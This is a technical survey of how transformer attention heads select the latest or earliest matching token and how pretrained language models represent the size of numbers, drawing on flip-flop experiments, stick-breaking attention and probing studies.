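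The head uses its fastest pairs to attend to the previous position and a very slow pair to attend to the start marker. After the usual division, the slow pair adds about 1.6 to the start marker's score and subtracts about 5.3 from any other token's score. This pair rotates only about a quarter turn over Gemma's 8,000-token window, so the start marker can remain the default even in a long text.

The Phi-1 head described above also has sinks, and they depend on the same slow pair that lowers the scores of distant tokens. This pair lowers the score for almost all of the more than 800 tokens that Jonasson examined. It raises the score for just two, an end-of-text marker at the beginning and the first line break, 204 tokens later. A sink of this kind comes from the content of a token's key, not simply from its early position. A head that attends strongly to the start marker may therefore have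 no preference for the earlier of two ordinary tokens that match equally well.

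## Finding the latest or earliest match

The value of something often changes over the course of a text. If a program contains x = 3, then x = 8 and later x = 5, the current value of x is 5, but all three assignments match a search for x. A head that reads the current value has to pick the latest match, and a head that reads the original value has to pick the earliest. The keys match equally well on content, so the head has to use position to choose among them.

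### A match bonus and a rise with position

A simple score for the latest match adds a bonus for matching to a small amount that rises with position:

score(j) = c · (B · match(j) + j/T).

Here match(j) is 1 if the key at position j matches and 0 otherwise, T is the length of the text, B is the bonus, and c scales the whole score. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses this score with B = 1 to prove that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can find the latest match in texts up to a chosen length.

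The bonus B has to exceed the whole range of the position term. In the hardest case, the only match is the first token and the query is at the end of the text. The match scores c(B + 1/T), while the last token, which doesn't match, scores c. The match scores higher only if B is greater than 1 − 1/T, so a bonus of 1 is just enough.

In the first layer of the same construction, the bonus for a match is smaller, worth only one and a half positions. A matching token one place back then outscores a non-matching current token, but a match two places back does not. The head therefore detects only whether the previous token matches, which is what Liu and colleagues need in that layer.

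Two matches can also be adjacent. Their scores then differ by c/T, so the later one gets exp(c/T) times as much attention as the earlier one. With c fixed at 100, this ratio is about 22,000 in a text of 10 tokens but only 1.1 in a text of 1,000. The scale c therefore has to grow with the text length T.

A rough count shows how fast. Up to T other tokens compete with the latest match, and each trails it by at least c/T. Their combined attention is at most T · exp(−c/T) times that of the latest match. Keeping this below a small number ε requires

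c ≥ T · ln(T/ε),

which is the T log T growth in Liu and colleagues' construction.

This count is pessimistic because it places every competitor just one step behind. With a bonus of 1, no two tokens have the same score, so the closest competitor trails by at least one step, the next by at least two, and so on. Adding up their attention shows that the latest match gets at least 1 − exp(−c/T) of the total. To keep its share at 95%, c only has to grow in proportion to T, and the extra factor of log T makes the error shrink as the text gets longer.

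Even the smaller requirement is hard to meet. Reaching a 95% share takes a bonus of about 1,500 in a text of 512 tokens and about 300,000 in a text of 100,000 tokens. For comparison, the diagonal head in Gemma 7B described above gave one token a score of 383.

### Steep and shallow distance penalties

Assignments in ordinary text are rarely adjacent, so a smaller rise in score per token can be enough. A distance penalty like ALiBi's has the same effect as a rise with position, because both change the score by a fixed amount per token. The table assumes a match bonus of 12 and shows the effect of three of ALiBi's slopes. The second column gives the later match's share of the two matches' combined attention.

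| Penalty per token | Share of the later of two matches 10 tokens apart | Spacing that gives the later match 95% | Farthest match that ties with a non-matching token at the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99.3% | 6 tokens | 24 tokens |
| 1/16 | 65% | 47 tokens | 192 tokens |
| 1/256 | 51% | 754 tokens | 3,072 tokens |

The steep penalty separates close updates well but fails if the latest one is more than 24 tokens back. The shallow penalty can reach thousands of tokens back but gives almost equal weight to updates 10 tokens apart. In every row, the last distance is about four times the one before it, because the slope cancels when we divide one by the other. A bonus of 12 therefore allows about four clearly separated updates at any slope, and only a larger bonus allows more.

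The last column compares the match with a single non-matching token. Against all the non-matching tokens together, the match gets at least half of the attention up to a distance of about 22 tokens with the steep penalty and about 1,650 with the shallow one. The shallow penalty's range shrinks by a larger fraction because the penalty barely lowers the scores of hundreds of nearby tokens.

### The flip-flop experiments

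In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested whether trained transformers reliably find the latest match. They named their task after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Each text alternates between instructions and bits. "Write" stores the bit that follows it, "ignore" has no effect, and the bit after "read" must be the last one written. After write 0, ignore 1, write 1, ignore 0 and read, the right answer is 1.

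The training texts each had 512 tokens. About 80% of the instructions were "ignore", and the rest were split evenly between "write" and "read". The main model had six layers and 19 million parameters, and it trained for 10,000 steps with 16 new texts per step.

Liu and colleagues then changed the mix of instructions. In sparse texts, 98% of the instructions were "ignore", so the latest write was often more than 100 tokens back, compared with about 20 on average in training. These texts test how far back a model can find a match. In dense texts, only 10% were "ignore", so many writes were close together, which tests whether the model can separate neighbouring matches. Each test contained about 350,000 reads.

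Almost all the transformers were perfect on new texts with the training mix, but they made sporadic errors on sparse and dense texts. The error rate varied widely with the random seed, and even within a single training run. Natural language models of the time, with up to 20 billion parameters, also made errors on a version about someone turning a light on and off, and their accuracy fell as the text grew longer.

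An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, made no errors on either test in any of 100 runs. It had one layer and 133,000 parameters and trained for only 500 steps. An LSTM can overwrite the old bit at each write, so it has no earlier matches to rule out at a read.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to find a remedy. Training with a penalty on attention spread over many tokens reduced errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them. Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense texts worked best, and 6 of 25 such runs made no errors in the tests. More training data with the original mix improved results on sparse texts but worsened them on dense ones. This is consistent with the trade-off between reach and separation, but the experiment does not show that the trade-off caused it.

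Sharper attention can also focus on the wrong token. Some one-layer models with the penalty attended almost entirely to an early write instead of the latest one. Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because the causal mask makes early positions visible to more queries, so the model encounters them more often in training.

Liu and colleagues tested another one-layer model, trained on texts of 500 tokens, on a text of 834 tokens with writes only at positions 1 and 34. Soon after the second write, the model correctly attended to it. Further on, its attention began to shift, and by the end it went entirely to recent tokens that contained no write.

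### Why a product of positions causes drift

A proof by Liu and colleagues suggests why this drift occurs. It concerns a single head in a model that represents position i by the number i/C, where C is a large constant. The four terms of the score then become a constant that depends on the two tokens, an amount proportional to the key's position j, an amount proportional to the query's position i, and the position-position term

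w · i · j / C²,

where w depends only on the head's weights. The proof uses two texts to show that w must be zero if the head is to find the latest write in texts of any length.

The only write in the first text is at the start. For a query at the last position, T, the last token's score contains w · T²/C², while every term in the first token's score grows at most in proportion to T. So w cannot be positive, because the last token would then outscore the write once T is large enough.

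The second text adds another write just before the end. Now the latest write is the one whose score contains a term close to w · T²/C². If w is negative, this term eventually pushes the latest write's score below the first one's. So w cannot be negative either.

A head can pass every test at its training length and still fail on longer texts. Suppose a match adds 12 to the score and the position-position term is 0.00004 · i · j. At a length of 500, this term adds about 10 to the last token's score, so a matching write at the start still scores 2 higher. At a length of 834, it adds about 28, and the write scores nearly 16 lower. The head then attends to recent tokens, as in the drift experiment.

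A head can still favour the latest match when w is zero. The term proportional to j makes the score rise with position. The term proportional to i can add a bonus that grows with the length of the text, because its size can depend on whether the key is a write. But training on texts of limited length does little to push w to exactly zero. The proof does not apply to ALiBi or rotary encoding, in which scores depend on the distance between positions rather than on their product.

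### Why the earliest match needs less than the latest

Without position encoding, finding the latest match is harder than finding the earliest. In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) prove this for transformers that have a causal mask and store each number in a fixed number of bits. They compare two idealised kinds of attention that always select a single token. If several keys share the highest score, one kind selects the earliest and the other the latest.

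Latest-match attention can always imitate earliest-match attention in two steps. First, every position searches for any match before it and records whether it found one. The head then searches for a match that recorded no earlier match. Only the first match in the text qualifies. For example, if positions 2, 4 and 5 match, positions 4 and 5 each record an earlier match, so only position 2 qualifies.

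Earliest-match attention cannot always reproduce latest-match attention, as the task of reading the previous token shows. Latest-match attention can treat every earlier token as a match, and the latest of these is always the previous token. With earliest-match attention, position 1 must match for position 2 to read it, but then position 3 would also select position 1 instead of position 2. No fixed labelling of the keys avoids this conflict. For similar reasons, models that use only earliest-match attention cannot detect in general whether a text contains a given unbroken sequence of tokens.

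Jerad and colleagues combine their proof with an earlier result by Li and Cotterell to show that, under these conditions, models with ordinary softmax attention recognise exactly the same sets of texts as earliest-match models, the weaker kind. This does not mean that a softmax head attends to the earliest match, since it still gives identical keys equal attention.

The causal mask makes finding the earliest match different from finding the latest. A token can attend to everything before it, so its representation can record whether it is the earliest match. It cannot record whether it is the latest match before the query, because that depends on later tokens, which the mask prevents it from attending to.

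Jerad and colleagues suggest that this weakness may explain the flip-flop errors, and that ALiBi may work well partly because it helps a model approximate the latest match. The link to those errors is loose, since most of the transformers that Liu and colleagues tested had position encodings. The theory also concerns what a model can represent, not what training will produce.

### Searching backwards from the query

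Stick-breaking attention builds a preference for the latest match into the way it calculates the weights. It starts at the key nearest the query and works backwards. Each key takes a fraction s of whatever attention is left, so

weight(j) = sⱼ · Π (1 − sₗ), multiplied over the keys l between j and the query.

Suppose each assignment to x gets 90% of the attention left over by later tokens, and other tokens get none. The latest assignment, x = 5, gets 0.9 of the attention, x = 8 gets 0.09 and x = 3 gets 0.009. The number of tokens between the assignments doesn't affect these weights, so the method avoids the trade-off between steep and shallow penalties.

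It has a different weakness. Tokens that do not match usually receive a little attention too, which leaves less for a match further back. If each takes 0.1% of the attention that remains, a thousand of them leave only 37%.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) removes this leakage with a stricter rule. A head turns each entry of its queries and keys into +1 or −1, and a query reads only from the most recent earlier position whose key matches it exactly. If no key matches, the head outputs zero. A program can therefore store each head's keys and values in a dictionary, where a new value for a key overwrites the old one. Looking up a key takes about the same time however long the text is.

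This rule gives training no useful gradient, since a small change in the weights usually leaves the selected token unchanged. Brösamle therefore trains with stick-breaking attention and gradually makes it more like the exact rule. The fraction that each key takes is

s = σ(α(q · k − c)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In a head with 64 entries, q · k is 64 for an exact match and at most 62 otherwise. Training raises the threshold c from 0 to 63, so that only exact matches lie above it, and then raises α to 10. At that point an exact match takes 99.995% of the remaining attention and any other key takes less than 0.005%.

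Brösamle proves that the output then differs from the exact rule's by at most 2n · exp(−α) times the norm of the largest value vector, where n is the number of tokens. To keep this bound fixed, α only has to grow with the logarithm of n. The scale of the match-plus-position score has to grow at least in proportion to n.

The gradual change is essential. When Brösamle used the exact rule in a 77-million-parameter model from the first training step, no query ever found a match. The model learned without attention and finished with a loss of 5.50, compared with 3.54 for the gradual method.

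In a recall test, small models read a list of token pairs and then had to give the second token of each pair when shown the first. Models with the exact rule, trained on lists of 8 pairs, got at least 99.5% right on lists of 4,096 pairs. Plain stick-breaking models trained the same way got between 0% and 23% right at that length. Setting all fractions below 0.1 to zero raised their accuracy above 90%, which shows that leakage had caused most of their errors.

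Brösamle also gave each of 64 tokens four different partners in turn. None of the models had seen such repeats in training. Models with the exact rule gave the latest partner a probability of 0.996 on average. Softmax models with rotary encoding also favoured the latest partner, but much less strongly, giving it 0.528 and the three older partners about 0.21 together.

Brösamle then trained language models with 29 million to 834 million parameters on web text. From 77 million parameters upwards, models with the exact rule predicted text about as well as softmax models a little over half their size. The largest exact-rule model had a loss of 2.66, compared with 2.51 for a softmax model of the same size. It found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of repetitive text 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the softmax model.

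The preference for the latest match does not seem to cause this gap. A 77-million-parameter model with ordinary stick-breaking attention reached a slightly lower loss than the softmax model (3.19 versus 3.26). The all-or-nothing matching and the difficulty of training it are more likely causes. In the largest model, for example, 56 of the 576 heads never found a match.

### Updated values in pretrained language models

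Several studies have tested whether pretrained models report the latest value of something that changes. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of interleaved updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "landform". Each category received between 3 and 400 values, and the model had to report the last value of each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates.

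Most errors were values that later updates had replaced. With few updates, models tended to return a value from just before the latest one. With more updates, the wrong answers came from earlier in the text, and eventually some did not appear in the text. Larger models lost less accuracy as updates increased, but a longer context window gave no measurable benefit.

The decline comes partly from having to track many things at once, not just from the length of the text. In one experiment, Wang and Sun kept the length fixed and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories, but its accuracy was below 5% with all 46. A score for a single search does not capture this difficulty.

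Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the latest value.

| Values per category | Accuracy on the first value | Accuracy on the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 300 | 25% | 3% |

Accuracy on the first value stayed at about 96% with up to 50 values per category. Over the whole range, every model did better on the first value than on the latest, but the size of the difference varied widely. OpenAI's o1 ranked first of the 39 models on first values and 35th on latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both.

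These results are only weak evidence for the theory that the earliest match is easier to find. The theory assumes no position encoding, but most of these models have it, and accuracy alone does not show where a model attends. The first values also appear together at the start of the stream, before any updates, whereas the latest values are scattered among updates to other categories.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, examined the internal workings of models that make such errors. They first gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, texts in which one variable changed repeatedly among unrelated lines. The model was almost perfect on texts of the same length without repeated changes. When the variable changed repeatedly, 331 of the model's 333 wrong answers were old values of that variable. The more recent of these old values came up more often than chance would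 predict, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found that, with few updates, wrong answers tended to come from early in the stream. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement.

Stronger models handle simple updates better. When prompts contained 256 old values of one variable, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Finding the latest mention of an item is not enough for logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, because a model must work through a chain of operations that depend on one another. On these logs, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when Guo and colleagues gave them the final state directly.

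The current value usually remains available inside the model even when the answer is wrong. A linear probe on the final layer's activations gave the current value an average probability of 85% when Qwen wrongly answered with an old value, and 82% when a Llama model did. But the share of attention going to old values, out of the total going to old and current values, was 19 percentage points higher when Qwen failed than when it succeeded.

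Guo and colleagues then used activation patching, replacing activations in failed runs with the corresponding ones from successful runs. Replacing the keys of the old values in Qwen closed 49% of the gap between the failed and successful answers. Replacing the key of the current value made the result worse. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, removing a set of heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of the errors, while removing random heads in the same layers corrected 9%. These experiments show that the attention scores cause at least some of the errors.

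One reason is that the attention on old values adds up, as it does for the three 39s in the Max-of-K example. If the current value scores 2 higher than each old value, it gets 88% of their combined attention when there is one old value but only 10% when there are 64. If scores rose with position, the oldest values would score even lower, but rotary encoding does not guarantee such a rise.

One experiment tested whether a stronger tie-break would help by adding an amount β to the attention scores of the current value in selected heads and subtracting β from those of the old values. This multiplies the attention that the current value gets relative to each old value by exp(2β). Choosing β separately for each input raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 42% to 89% without making any correct answer wrong. With one fixed β, Qwen2.5-14B hardly improved. The method needs a separate program to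 identify the current value, so it shows that the scores affect the answer but does not give the model a way to find the latest value itself.

The latest mention of a variable can also be the wrong one to use. For example, a person may switch their preference from visual learning to reading, then later mention that they used to prefer visual learning. Guo and colleagues moved such a remark closer to the question without changing its wording. Qwen then returned the old value 37% of the time, up from 15%, while GPT-4o never did. A head that always picked the latest mention would fail here, because the model has to distinguish statements that set a value from those that only mention it.

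### Which earlier occurrence a head copies from

A similar ambiguity arises for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If "Ann" was followed by "Smith" at one point and "Jones" at another, an induction head could copy either. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) separates these cases into tasks where a model must return the token just before or just after the first or last occurrence of a repeated token.

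Small models trained on text with few repeats may never learn to choose among several matches. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes models trained to copy passages with different amounts of repetition. The model trained with the least repetition worked well on similar text but much worse when the same sequences appeared several times. It seems to find what to copy by matching content, since repeats would not cause errors in a model that calculated the position to copy from.

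Pretrained models do not simply take the latest occurrence either. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Sixteen stood out because copying from the occurrence they attended to helped predict the next token. Always copying from the latest occurrence gave only part of this benefit.

In some heads, the match bonus also grows with the length of the match. Oskin found 107 heads that responded clearly when a single token matched, and 101 of them responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches. Suppose each additional matching token added 1 to the score and distance subtracted 1/256 per token. A two-token match would then outscore a one-token match that was less than 256 tokens more recent, so an old assignment worded like the question could outscore the current one.

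Choosing the occurrence with the longest matching run of preceding tokens gave the same result as Oskin's sixteen heads only about half the time, so match length does not fully explain which occurrence the heads select.

Position is also a poor guide to the order of distant matches. Oskin found that beyond a few thousand tokens, only the slowly rotating pairs still matter in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These pairs barely rotate over short distances, so they give almost the same score to two distant assignments 20 tokens apart. To pick the later one, a head would need another cue, such as information from an earlier layer about which assignment came second.

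## How pretrained models represent the size of numbers

A head in a pretrained language model could find the largest number as the Max-of-K models do, with one ranking of the keys for every query. For this, the residual stream would need a magnitude direction, a vector w for which w · x rises with the size of the number at that position. If the query-key matrix turned the query into a multiple of this vector, so that Mᵀxᵢ = s·w, then

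score(i, j) = s (w · xⱼ),

and larger numbers would get higher scores. The Max-of-K models had every reason to learn such a direction because they trained on nothing else. Language models meet numbers as prices, years, page references and telephone numbers, and in many of these uses size is irrelevant.

### How numbers become tokens

A number's size may not be available in the first layer. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) compares Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, with Mistral 7B, which gives each digit its own token. In Llama 3, the query-key table of a first-layer head has separate columns for 998 and 999. In Mistral, 998 and 38 both end in the token 8, so earlier layers have to combine the digits before a head can rank the numbers.

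The causal mask restricts where a model can represent a number's full size. At the first digit of 998, the model has processed only a 9, and the number could still be 9, 95 or 9,000. The full size can be present only at the last digit or later, so a head that ranks whole numbers has to take its keys from those positions.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, followed this process in Llama-2-7B, which also reads numbers digit by digit. After the first layer, their probe gave nearly the same prediction for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10 its predictions were close to the true values, but they became noisier in late layers. At each digit of an eight-digit number, a probe could read the value of the digits up to that point, such as 123 at the 3 of 12345678, but less exactly as more digits were read.

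### Reading size with a linear probe

Zhu and colleagues used 9,000 addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. For each layer of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, they trained a linear probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from the activation at its last digit. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values in every layer, and probes with an extra hidden layer did no better. They also trained probes to predict a random number of the same length that did not appear in the problem. These probes had larger errors, so the original probes must have used more than the number's length.

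The predictions were not precise, however. In every layer, fewer than half fell within 1% of the true number.

To test whether the models use these values, Zhu and colleagues shifted the residual stream of Mistral-7B along the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19. The model then gave a larger answer in 73% of problems. For 2936 + 3519, for example, the answer changed from 6455 to 12515. Any increase counted as a success, so the experiment shows only that the direction controls the answer's rough size. The direction came from a probe that reads the answer from the residual stream at the end of the prompt. A head that ranks the input numbers would instead read a direction at the positions of those numbers, where the experiment did not change the residual stream.

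Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, used pairs of numbers with one in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In the best layer of Mistral-7B, a single linear probe predicted the logarithms of numbers in both notations with an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%. On numbers from scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may store in different subspaces.

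The probes also depended on the number format. One trained only on ordinary decimals reached an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. The probe trained on both formats found a direction that works for both in these prompts. But many other directions fit one format equally well, so training on that format alone can't single out the shared one. For the same reason, an attention head that learned to rank plain decimals could rank numbers in scientific notation less accurately.

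An R² of 0.998 also allows a typical error of about a third of a doubling, or 27%, because the numbers had between 2 and 9 digits and so covered almost 27 doublings. The median error was far smaller, at 2.3%, but that is still 23 times the difference between 998 and 999.

### Evenly spaced or compressed

Researchers disagree about the shape of number representations partly because "linear" has two meanings. It can mean that a probe can read a number's size along a straight direction, or that equal differences between numbers are equal distances along that direction. Zhu and colleagues' probes support only the first meaning, because they were trained to predict the logarithm of the number. Along the direction they found, the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 500 to 1,000.

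A probe is a poor way to determine how a model spaces numbers, because whoever trains it chooses the target. If the numbers lie on a curve through many dimensions, one direction may follow the number and another its logarithm, and a probe could find either. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which activations vary most and does not use the numbers' values. They took numbers near successive powers of ten and measured the factor β by which the distance from one power to the next grows. Even spacing gives a β of 10, logarithmic spacing gives 1, and stronger compression gives less than 1. They then repeated the analysis with partial least squares, which uses the numbers' values to choose the direction.

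| Model | β with PCA | β with partial least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Mistral-7B's spacing of numbers looks logarithmic by the first method and roughly even by the second, although the second estimate is very uncertain and comes from a different layer. The 1.14 for Llama-3.1-8B means little because that model's numbers were barely in order along the PCA direction (rank correlation 0.41).

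Length is a possible confounder because the base-10 logarithm of a number is close to its number of digits, so a direction that encodes only length would look logarithmic. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked this with random strings of letters, ordered as if they were numbers in base 26. In Mistral-7B, the rank correlation was 0.89 for the letters and 0.96 for the numbers. Longer strings rank higher in this scheme, so length alone could produce much of the order. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.45 for the letters and 0.97 for the numbers.

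Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, separated the effect of a number's size from that of its digit count. Under Weber's law, people notice a difference between two quantities when it exceeds a certain proportion of their size, as a logarithmic scale would predict. Cacioli measured the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In all 16 later layers of both models, the distances followed differences in logarithms more closely than plain differences. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic model explained 83% to 88% of the variation and the plain one 14% to 32%. Digit count had a separate effect but accounted for only 8% to 15% of the variation, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm of size.

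This is good evidence for compression over the whole range, but it provides little information about neighbouring numbers. Above 10, every number in the set except 15 ends in 0, so a pattern that repeats with the last digit was unlikely to show up. Cacioli planned to look for such patterns only if the other models fitted badly, and did not run that analysis because they fitted well.

### Digits and circles

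Studies that use every number in a range do find repeating patterns. Levy and Geva trained probes that place each digit d on a circle at an angle of 36d degrees, so that ten digits make a full turn. They tested the probes on numbers up to 2,000 that were not in the training set. Reading one digit at a time, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Reading the whole number from one large circle worked less than 1% of the time. The Llama result is more surprising because Llama receives a number such as 375 as a single token, with nothing to mark its digits.

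They also tested whether Llama uses these circles. Turning a digit's point halfway round the circle should add 5 to the digit, or subtract 5 if it is 5 or more. For the prompt "375 + 0 =", moving the tens digit's point this way should change the answer to 325. The change produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a close one in about half. Steering along a straight direction towards a specific number succeeded in less than 1% of cases. This is consistent with the 73% that Zhu and colleagues reported, because they counted any larger answer as a success.

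Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine a line with circles. In their account, the activation for a number n is a linear function of

n, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They call the resulting curve a helix. Its circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the part with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. To test the helix in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they gave the model an addition problem and replaced the activation of the first number with the helix's value for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the output score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation for that number. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. They also found helices in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

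A linear probe can succeed on a helix, as it did on the curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because n is one of the helix's coordinates. It can also fit a compressed scale such as the logarithm, especially over a narrow range. A straight line explains about 99% of the variation in the logarithm between 500 and 1,000, and about 76% between 1 and 1,000. In GPT-J's helix, the main direction of variation is roughly linear in n up to 99 but jumps at 100, so a head that relied on it might misrank two-digit and three-digit numbers.

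The repeating patterns hold enough information to identify individual numbers. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe on the token embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 and tested them on numbers left out of training. A probe built from sine waves recovered almost every number exactly in most models, and did much better than probes that predicted the number or its logarithm along one direction. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can add well without a strong wave pattern.

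Wave patterns also persist in layers after the embeddings. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes read numbers in ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking with over 90% accuracy in most of the layers and models tested. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did poorly on these sentences, while probes trained on the sentences worked on both. The 0.998 that Yuchi and colleagues obtained on synthetic prompts is therefore a weak guide to what a probe or an attention head could read in normal text.

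*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that number embeddings can have a periodic pattern when a linear probe cannot read the last digit from them. Peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people favour round numbers. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger signal at period 10, but a linear probe for the last digit scored about 0 on them and 85 on the transformer's, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In both models, the average embedding differed between last digits, but the LSTM's embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the ten groups overlapped.

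### Telling 8 from 9 and 998 from 999

These shapes differ most in how they treat neighbouring numbers.

| Representation | Step from 8 to 9 | Step from 998 to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | 1 | 1 |
| Base-2 logarithm | 0.17 | 0.0014 |
| Circle for the last digit | 36 degrees | 36 degrees |

Suppose a head scores numbers in proportion to their logarithms, and the score for 9 exceeds the score for 8 by 3. Then 9 gets about 95% of the pair's attention. At the same scale, the score for 999 exceeds the score for 998 by only 0.026, so 999 gets 50.6%. The head would still handle many lists well, because the largest number's score leads by 3 or more whenever that number is at least 12.5% larger than the runner-up.

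For the score of 999 to exceed that of 998 by 3, the scores would have to span about 20,700 between 1 and 999. If the numbers were evenly spaced on a line, the span would be about 3,000. This is the minimum for any head that ranks all the numbers in one fixed order, because each of the 998 steps from 1 to 999 must add at least 3. Even the diagonal head in Gemma 7B reached only 383, so a single head seems unlikely to rank three-digit numbers exactly, however well the residual stream encodes them.

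Noise makes neighbouring numbers even harder to tell apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. When they added numbers by adding their points on this line, less than 20% of the sums up to 100 were correct, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right. An R² of 0.997 on this range corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, which is larger than the gap of 1 between neighbours.

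Yuchi and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared two numbers by their predicted sizes. Across their models, accuracy began to fall when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two and reached chance when they were within about 15% of each other, as 800 and 900 are.

Circles avoid the problem of small steps but do not put numbers in order. The digits 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle, and any linear projection of the circle rises for half a turn and then falls. A head that reads one circle can test whether two last digits match, but to rank the digits it would need more circles or a linear component. To rank numbers with several digits, it would also have to give the hundreds priority over the tens and the tens priority over the units.

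### Numbers that look alike

Llama 3 8B seems to compare numbers using their digits rather than noisy estimates of their size. Noisy estimates should make it confuse 121 with 122 far more often than with 821. Levy and Geva gave the model pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit and asked which was larger, and they found that closeness in value hardly mattered. The model made mistakes on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% that differed in the tens and 8% that differed in the hundreds.

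Digits can also mislead a model because 785 shares more digits with 685 than with 791, which is closer in value. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the distance between the numbers on a logarithmic scale and with the edit distance, the number of characters one has to change, add or delete to turn one number into the other. On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%. Writing the numbers as int(785) or str(785), which programmers use to mark integers and text, shifted the ratings towards one measure or the other, but the ratings still reflected both.

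Llama-3.1-8B's internal representations also mix numerical distance with edit distance. A probe trained to predict the logarithmic distance between two numbers produced values that correlated at 0.92 with that distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Some of the correlation with edit distance is expected, because numbers that share a first digit also tend to be close in value. The two measures overlap in the ratings too, where together they explain less than the 82% sum of their separate shares. The probe's table of distances is clearer evidence of the mixture, because it has extra stripes away from the diagonal that edit distance would produce but numerical size would not.

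In a practical version of the task, the model had to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791 parts per million of a chemical when the target was 785. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly chose the tube with the more similar digits (here, 685) in 37% of three-digit problems, and GPT-4o did so in 0.02%. With five digits, the rates were 47% and 0.4%. This task requires the closest number, not the largest, so an attention head that only matched digits could produce the same error.

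### Sizes that a model contains but does not use

Models can fail at comparisons even when the answer can be decoded from their activations with a probe. Yuchi and colleagues trained a linear classifier as a probe on the activation at the end of the question "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and compared its accuracy with that of the models' own answers.

| Model | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of the model's answer |
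|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98% | 51% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 94% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 70% |

GPT-4.1, whose activations are not public, answered 94% correctly. Part of the gap is due to the prompt, which contained one worked example. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in that example. All the models improved with more examples.

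The classifier may also do part of the comparison itself. If the activation contains the logarithms of both numbers along two directions, the classifier can subtract one from the other, which is a linear operation, and the sign of the result gives the answer. It could then score well even if the model never compared the numbers. Yuchi and colleagues argue that four of their seven open models do make the comparison internally, because when the numbers were close, the classifiers for these models were much more accurate than subtracting the predicted sizes.

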